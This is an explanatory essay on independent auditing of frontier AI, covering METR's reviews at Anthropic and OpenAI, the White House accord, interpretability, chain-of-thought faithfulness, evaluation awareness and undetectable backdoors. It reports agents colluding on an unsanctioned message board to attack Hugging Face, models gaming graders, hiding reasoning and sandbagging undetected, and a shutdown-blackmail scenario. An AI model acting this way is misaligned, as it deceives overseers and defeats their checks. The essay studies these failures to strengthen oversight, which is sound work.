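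An auditor who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the company can neither watch the tests nor swap the model. The auditor can use the derivatives of *f<sub>w</sub>* to calculate which changes to an input push the output towards a failure, instead of guessing. They can also train the model a little more to find out whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed, and study the model's internal calculations for signs of what its answers leave out.

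Smaller additions to query access can help too. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before answering. The review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Those answers still depend on the company's honesty, although a precise answer is easier to prove false later than a vague assurance.

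Outsiders can learn many facts about the company itself, such as whether it left bad results out of a report, only from its records and staff. Records alone may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. At the benefits authority's supplier, an auditor might learn more from an hour with the engineer who updates the database of law than from a year of meeting minutes.

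### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI models do much of the work of building their successors, a company's abilities could grow faster than outsiders can assess them. Outsiders cannot measure this speedup by testing released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump in an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The scores of its unreleased models made that explanation hard to defend.

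METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and held around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The project took about six person-months. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, compute figures and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it expected, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. Most outside testers, by contrast, can query the models but get few internal records.

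The public part of the analysis uses an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's best scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the individual scores. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Using evidence beyond the index, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

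METR's caution about a survey result shows why an outside analyst is useful. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because a researcher who writes code faster may still wait just as long for a training run. A company trying to look impressive, or a critic trying to alarm people, could have published the figure without that explanation.

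Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose any redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

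Anthropic said that the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is serious, but it only justifies withholding the evidence from the public and rivals. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report, which would give it to people who have a duty to act on it and need not publish it.

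METR also reviewed what Anthropic had written on the same subject in its August 2026 risk report, and could compare the public and private versions. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. No sentence in the public version was false, and only someone with both versions could have noticed how much the wording left out. California's SB 53 does not provide for anyone to make this comparison.

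METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

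### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In its other major inquiry of 2026, METR sought to establish how OpenAI agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together in the July attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, conducted the inquiry. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site at OpenAI.

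METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

On-site access was essential because nobody could have reconstructed the agents' cooperation by querying a public model. Conclusions about what the agents did and wrote are firmer than those about their motives, since a model's written reasoning does not always reveal what determined its behaviour. Six days spent on one incident also cannot show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave elsewhere, or whether the company's safeguards are generally adequate.

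Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that the team explained its methods but did not publish its code or prompts. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as the investigators can. If so, the inquiry gave the public more to check than the longer one at Anthropic, where METR saw a great deal but could show little of it. An incident report can often describe what went wrong without helping rivals build better models, so companies have less excuse for redacting one.

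### Who pays, who redacts and what follows a bad finding

METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, but accepted free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because tokens are worth money and METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to oversee a company with thousands. Gyges also traces some of METR's grant money through an intermediary to a charity whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but cannot prove that the donors meant it to reach METR. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees.

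Evaluators may depend on a company more for access than for tokens. An evaluator of frontier models has little to offer without the companies' cooperation, and a company can choose a more agreeable evaluator next time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These rules are sensible, but Anthropic chooses its evaluators and decides whether they meet the rules.

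Financial auditing has the same weakness, since the company pays the firm that checks its accounts. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* treats the collapse as evidence that auditors have their reputations at stake, but the risk to its reputation did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

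American law now has other rules to protect auditors' independence from the companies that pay them. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors, not the managers, appoints a listed company's auditor. The auditor may not keep the client's books or sell it many kinds of consulting, and the act created a public board to register, inspect and discipline audit firms. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must report this publicly, along with any recent disagreements between them. AI companies could adopt this disclosure rule by contract today, which would discourage them from replacing an evaluator for being too critical.

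Financial auditors also have two advantages that a contract cannot give an AI auditor. They check standardised statements against accounting rules that took decades to develop, and the past sales they examine are fixed, whereas an AI system may behave differently when it is being audited.

The rights to redact and to block publication vary even between reviews of the same company by the same evaluator. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even an unused veto weakens the evidence, because readers may never hear of a review that the company did block. For the November assessment, METR could at least tell readers that material was missing. An earlier METR pilot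 covered the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's report on that pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. A company gives up little by allowing such a statement, which helps readers judge how far to rely on a report.

The response to a bad finding depends mostly on the company's goodwill. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research, and found that the company's evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The argument relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since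 the model's release. It published its original review and an updated one that covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

Publishing both versions was good practice, because it let readers see what the company had corrected. The episode also weakens the charge that METR merely approves what Anthropic writes. But METR could not have compelled a correction, and the model had been in use for months. If the conclusion had been wrong, nobody involved in the review could have withdrawn the model. The benefits authority would have more power, because its contract can make a failed audit a ground for suspension.

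### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to the Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), the companies' pledges have four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is "morally binding", which means it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of it as telling the companies to police themselves.

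The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What each company has pledged | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
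| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping its pledges | 31 January 2027 |

These pledges are voluntary too, and they set no date by which an auditor must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The order is also awkward, because companies are to hire auditors up to a month before they must have the standards the auditors would presumably check. Each company is to write its own standards, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty.

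Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safeguards and then assess them. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and submit to independent review of their own work. Schellman would benefit if such rules favoured accredited firms, but the accord does leave these questions open.

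The accord may still have some effect, because once a company has named an auditor and a board committee, journalists and shareholders can ask what the auditor reported and how the committee responded. Illinois will apply the same idea more firmly by requiring yearly audits.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An audit that takes three months describes a company as it was three months ago. Brinsa similarly points out that employees may already be using a new model in their research while the public record covers only earlier models. This delay is the main argument for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work continuously inside a company with much the same access as its staff.

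Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the arrangement in September 2026 as a way to verify that companies were keeping a promise to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would welcome such evaluators. By 20 October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

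The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, set out its conditions in an open letter that the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed. As summarised in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter asks that evaluators

- have the same access to systems, data, tools and workplaces as the company's own risk assessors;
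- be able to speak directly to the board;
- be free to publish their results;
- have protection from retaliation;
- come from several organisations with different specialities and points of view.

The coalition includes METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Miles Brundage founded. Its members would benefit from good terms of access, but the conditions would also serve the public. This is particularly true of the right to reach the board, because the managers who run a risky project should not control what the directors hear about it.

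Critics think that evaluators who share an office with the people they assess will lose their detachment. Chiodo imagines them going to staff drinks on Fridays and becoming reluctant to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Having several organisations in each company, as the forum proposes, would help, because a group that had grown too friendly would risk being contradicted by another. Regularly rotating staff would also help, but people would leave just as they had learned how the company works.

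Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic may redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose, while Edwards expects companies to make political and commercial decisions about what to remove. Some details are dangerous to publish, so a total ban on redaction is unrealistic. It would be better to have a third party, such as a court-appointed expert or a government office, settle disputes over whether a redaction fits the agreed grounds. The November assessment shows why this is needed, because readers have only Anthropic's word that it removed no more than it had to.

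Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges finds the comparison badly misleading, because supervisors have the state's authority while a company can ask METR to leave. Gyges is right about the difference in power, but the companies have offered access now and no law yet gives an American official the same access. The alternative in late 2026 is therefore often no outside examination at all. The danger is that governments will treat the voluntary arrangement as a reason not to create a compulsory one.

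There may also be too few people to do the work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, since nobody else can properly examine that role's work. Six people cannot cover every role at a company of Anthropic's size, but they can examine a few important questions thoroughly if they, rather than the company, choose the questions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. Hugging Face is a possible evaluator of Anthropic and was the target of the July attack.

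### Who sets the standards and checks the auditors

As of late 2026, no generally accepted standard defines a rigorous audit of a frontier model. Some proposals would create a single independent or semi-independent body to test models. Others would let many private auditors, often called independent verification organisations, certify that models meet set requirements, as the Center for Democracy and Technology explains.

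A single standards body would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. It could also collect evidence from several companies and recognise problems they share. But if the industry financed it and chose its directors, a weak standard would spread to every company. A market of auditors avoids dependence on one institution and lets auditors try different methods, but it also gives them a reason to please their customers. A combined system could have one public body write the standards and inspect the auditors, while several firms compete to do the audits. Financial auditing in the United States works roughly like this.

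California has begun to build such a system. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these measures, supports them.

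Registration could exclude incompetent firms and give the state a way to punish dishonest ones. If the requirements are expensive, it could also exclude academics and small nonprofits, leaving the work to large firms that sell other services to the companies they assess. Writing standards too early is also risky. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to design tests that measure what assessors want to know. A fixed list of tests would encourage developers to train their models to pass them.

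Rules about auditors' conduct are safer to set now than rules about which tests they use. An auditor can disclose its clients, publish the scope of its audit and state what it was not allowed to see, whatever the best test turns out to be. The benefits authority can demand this without waiting for a state register to make it mandatory. It can choose and pay the auditor itself, require the supplier to cooperate, and keep the right to publish the conclusions.

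## Reading what happens inside a model

An auditor who obtains a supplier's weights can run the model on any claim and see its output, but cannot learn by reading the weights how the model reaches its decisions. Ordinary software is easier to inspect because people wrote it. If a program refuses claimants whose income is above a limit, a programmer can find the line of source code that compares income with the limit and work out what the program will do with any income.

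Nobody wrote the part of a model that handles income limits. Whatever the model learned about them is spread across many of its weights, which also serve other purposes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the company does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

Even for simple addition, language models can use methods unlike those taught in school. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent each number as a point on a helix and add two numbers by combining their positions, much as one adds hours on a clock face. When Anthropic examined how a Claude model adds 36 and 59, it found that one set of calculations estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when researchers asked how it had done so, it falsely described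 the school method of carrying the one.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside models. Most of its methods examine activations, the numbers that each layer calculates from an input and passes to the next layer. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one input to the next, activations reflect what the model is doing with a specific input.

### Probes and features

A probe tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. Suppose an auditor suspects that the benefits model registers whether a claimant speaks little English. The auditor runs several hundred files from such claimants and several hundred from others through the model, records the activations *h*, and fits a simple formula, score = *u* · *h* + *b*, that gives high scores to one group and low scores to the other. If the formula also separates files that the auditor did not use to fit it,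 the activations contain that information.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. In all six models studied, the best probe scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one. A probe that scored 0.7 would rank three in ten of these pairs wrongly, so it would be unreliable for classifying any single prompt.

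Probes find only what researchers think to look for, and a model may hold information that it does not use. A probe that detects poor English in claims does not show that the model refuses claims because of poor English. To test that, the auditor would have to alter the activations along the direction *u* and see whether the decision changes.

Another method looks for concepts that nobody has named in advance. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

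*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

For any one input, almost all the coefficients *a* are zero. Each direction *d* is a feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Anthropic tried this on a model it had deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers. One supposed flaw was that the grader favoured recipes containing chocolate, and the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that features representing the grader's biases were active in every conversation, including those unrelated to food.

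A later test was less encouraging. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked AI agents to work out what was wrong with a model of this kind, and gave some of them a dictionary of features trained on generic text. The dictionary had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the hidden aim behind the chocolate, and it did not reliably help the agents succeed. In earlier work, such dictionaries had helped only when researchers trained them on the same data as the model. An auditor of the benefits model would probably need a dictionary trained on benefit claims.

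### Tracing the steps behind an answer

Researchers learn more from features when they can see how the features affect one another. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". They wanted to know whether it had worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised the answer.

1. They built a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for some of the original's components. *Circuit Tracing* sets out the method.
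2. They traced which features had strengthened which others on this phrase. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". There was also a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.
3. They returned to the original model and suppressed the Dallas features. The Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals.
4. They swapped the Texas features for California features taken from a similar phrase about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

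The swap is good evidence because the researchers' account predicted a new answer and the model gave it. But the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words, and a claimant's file may contain thousands of words. The replacement model is also only an approximation, and it leaves one major component, the attention layers, unexplained. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, researchers have no accepted way to measure whether such an account reflects the model's calculations or is an interpretation people have imposed on them.

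Lindsey and colleagues warned that their method could easily miss the calculations that matter most for safety, so failing to find a problem with this method is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced a method that explains a model's activations in plain language. They train two copies of the model together. One turns an activation *h* into a short text, the other turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*, and training reduces the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The second copy can rebuild the activation well only if the text carries much of its information. In the versions they tested, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

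This helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The texts suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. Agents with the new tool could also identify the hidden aim of the chocolate-loving model without seeing its training data. But the texts often contained false details about the model's input, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than specific statements and confirm their findings by other means.

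Two leading teams have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced the change at Google DeepMind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. The resulting tools can help investigators follow up a suspicion, but they will not soon give regulators a full account of how a model makes decisions.

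### What models write about their own reasoning

Reading a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, takes no special tools, and METR relied on it in its work at OpenAI. The usefulness of this reasoning depends on whether it mentions what influenced the answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether the written reasoning of 12 open-weight models discloses when a hint has changed their answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions, first normally and then with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as the cause and had another AI model judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on it. Across almost 42,000 runs, hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the judge found an acknowledgement in 7,161 of them, or about 70 percent. The rate ranged from 40 percent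 for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
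| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The benefits authority should worry most about the top two rows. A claimant's file may record that the authority refused an earlier claim, or contain an official's opinion of the claimant. Both resemble the hints that the models were least likely to acknowledge.

The percentages depend heavily on the method. A different way of judging the same cases gave 83 percent overall. For DeepSeek-R1, Young measured 75 percent where an earlier study had found 39, partly because the new hints were more explicit. The earlier study found 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes another kind of gap, in which a model makes a mistake in its written steps but still reaches the right answer, so some of the computation behind the answer must have happened outside those steps.

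The answer that users see is much less informative than the reasoning before it. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found the hint mentioned in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 such cases and found that the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent of them and only in the answer in 0.5 percent. A supplier that passes on only the finished draft therefore withholds most of the evidence, and the authority's contract should require it to keep the full reasoning.

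*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The hint might lead the model to an argument that then determines its answer, in which case the written account is incomplete but not invented. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as deceit, but a claimant whose file contained the hint would still receive an explanation that left out something that influenced the decision.

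Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions, such as a model answering yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Models trained to reason at length made such errors less often than other models, but still made some.

Written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring the newest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, so a model can become harder to check even as its behaviour improves.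 Lindsey notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring as "progressively diminishing".

### When a model recognises a test

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model which recognises a test can produce misleadingly good or bad results. It may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences.

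Models do not always say so in writing when they notice that they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6 by turning its activations into text at 50 random points in each response. They flagged a response if any of the 50 texts referred to a test. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5 percent of responses, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. In one scenario, the model learned that the engineer about to shut it down was having an affair. It did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but the text produced from its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

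A model can recognise a test without acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they had written that they were being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That was the right decision if the evaluator could not tell whether this recognition had changed the model's behaviour.

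More realistic tests help. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had prompts from 11 evaluations rewritten to sound like ordinary requests, measured recognition of the tests fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The benefits authority can make its tests realistic more easily than people who test for rare catastrophes, because it can mix old claims with known outcomes in with each day's new ones, in the same format and at the same hours.

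### Faults that no test would find

Realistic tests still cover a finite number of cases. Suppose a dishonest engineer has planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁴⁰ possibilities. A computer trying a billion a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered less than one in ten trillion of them. Testing thirty thousand random claims without a failure can show that ordinary errors are rare, but it gives almost no evidence about whether someone has hidden a fault.

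*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in some cases, an inspector cannot find a backdoor by studying the model's weights. The proof concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as "grant" and "refuse", built by a malicious trainer who keeps a secret key.

The more general result covers models that inspectors can only query. The trainer can add a backdoor to any such model, and no inspector with a realistic amount of computing power can find an input on which the original and the backdoored version differ. In the other result, the inspector can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but the result covers only certain training methods based on random features, which are much simpler than language model training. Here too, the inspector cannot distinguish a model with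 a backdoor from a clean one. The trainer can even use the agreed method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions. The query result, for example, assumes digital signatures that nobody can feasibly forge. Both results also assume an inspector with realistic limits on computing time, since unlimited computing power would expose the backdoor.

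The theorem does not show that a backdoor in a modern language model can survive inspection of the weights, or that accidental faults are equally well hidden. Most backdoors that researchers have studied come from poisoned training data, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) separates these from the kind in the theorem. In 2025, Goldwasser and another group of colleagues showed that for some tasks a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and the colleagues who proved the theorem with her called their results decisive against current forms of accountability when one party trains a model for another. This is right about any certificate that promises a model has no backdoor, but too strong for audits in general, which catch plenty of ordinary faults.

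### Narrower guarantees and simpler models

Mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, if the property is simple enough. Suppose one unit in a small network calculates max(0, 2*x* − 1), and the input *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The output then lies between 0 and 0.2. A verifier calculates such ranges through every layer to bound the final result. It might prove, for instance, that a rounding error in a claimant's income cannot turn an award into a refusal.

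The ranges tend to widen at each layer, so for a large model the limits are often too loose to be useful. A harder problem is that nobody knows how to write "applies benefits law correctly" as a formula. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers describe the relevant part of the world mathematically and prove that an AI system will stay within set limits there. Such a proof is only as reliable as the description, and describing a claimant's circumstances in full is much harder than describing the movements of a lift.

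It is easier to prove things about the ordinary software around the model. A few lines of code can ensure that no refusal goes out without an official's signature and that every paragraph of law cited in a draft exists in the current database. These guarantees hold whatever the model produces, but they do not ensure that the official has read the draft.

The authority could also use a simpler model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly, rather than explanations of models they cannot. Income limits and waiting periods are easy to write as ordinary code. Young describes a related method in which a language model translates a question into a short program, which then calculates the answer. The program is an accurate account of the calculation, although the model may have mistranslated the question.

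This does not work for open-ended questions, such as whether a claimant had good cause to leave a job. The authority could have the language model find the relevant facts and cite the pages they came from, an official confirm those facts, and code apply the fixed rules. Someone would have to update the code whenever the law changed, but most of the model's mistakes would be in facts that an official can check against a document.

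### What a refused claimant could be told

Suppose the system drafts a refusal on the stated ground that the claimant resigned without good cause. The authority could offer several explanations, which differ in how much they reveal about the model.

| Explanation | Is it true to the model? |
|---|---|
| "The model refused your claim because you resigned." | It repeats what the model wrote. Something else in the file, such as an earlier refusal, may have decided the result. |
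| "When we changed your file to show that you were dismissed, the model drafted an award in 19 of 20 runs." | Yes, as a description of how the model behaves on this file. It does not reveal the steps in between. |
| "Features for resignation influenced the draft." | Perhaps in part, if experiments on the model confirm it. Specialists would need hours or days per case. |
| "The official read your letter of 3 March and found that you resigned without good cause." | It does not describe the model. It is a reason for the decision, provided the official really did this. |

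The experiment in the second row is the most useful evidence about the model that the authority could realistically provide. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations in much the same way, by changing an input and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Interpretability tools did not improve results in its evaluation. The authority needs only query access to run the experiment, but the supplier must have kept the version of the model, the instructions and the legal database used to produce the original draft.

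The authority should also change details that should not matter, such as the claimant's name or the record of an earlier refusal. If the draft then changes from a refusal to an award, the claimant has strong grounds for appeal, whatever reasons the model wrote. If the draft stays the same, the detail may still have affected it in combination with others, so a single experiment cannot rule out bias.

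For most appeals, the official's own reason matters more than the model's. A claimant can win by showing a tribunal that the letter of 3 March describes unpaid wages, without knowing anything about the model's activations. But if the official copied the reason from the draft, the claimant is arguing against a reason that may have little to do with how the model reached its result. The authority can check for copying by having officials decide a sample of claims before they see the draft, and comparing how often they agree with the model on those claims and on claims where they saw the draft first.

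## Proving which model produced an answer

Changing one detail in a claimant's file and running the model again is informative only if the same model answers both times. The supplier runs the model on its own computers, so it could use one model for live claims and another for the experiment. The authority would see only the two drafts and could not confirm that the same model wrote both.

Services sometimes depart from the model they advertise, often by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which some companies' versions of the open-weight model Kimi K2 were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version when using software tools. It also describes a fault in Anthropic's service that stopped the model from choosing the most likely next words. Anthropic did not notice for weeks, even though some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese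 characters.

A supplier could also swap in a cheaper model to save money, or deliberately alter one claimant's draft. A method that reliably detects the cheaper model may be almost useless for detecting the altered draft, so the authority has to decide which risk concerns it more.

### What a commitment leaves open

A language model picks its words partly at random, so its output depends on the weights, the input and a seed *r*, the number that starts the random number generator. The supplier claims that *y* = *f<sub>w</sub>*(*x*, *r*), where *w* is the set of weights whose published commitment is *c* = *H*(*w*), *x* is the file the authority sent and *y* is the draft it got back.

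The commitment fixes only the weights *w*, so a supplier can store the right weights and still answer every request with another model. It could also run the right weights on the wrong input, for instance by adding a hidden instruction to be strict with claimants who resigned, or edit the draft after the model has finished. A useful proof therefore has to connect the weights, the input, the seed and the output. If the supplier adds its own standing instructions, it has to commit to those too.

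### Why running the model again gives different words

The obvious way to check which model produced an answer is to give an auditor the weights, the input and the seed, and see whether rerunning the model produces the same answer. It often doesn't, even when everyone is honest.

Computers store most numbers in a model to only a few significant digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 at each step and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, splits long sums into pieces. How it splits them can depend on how many other customers' requests it is handling.

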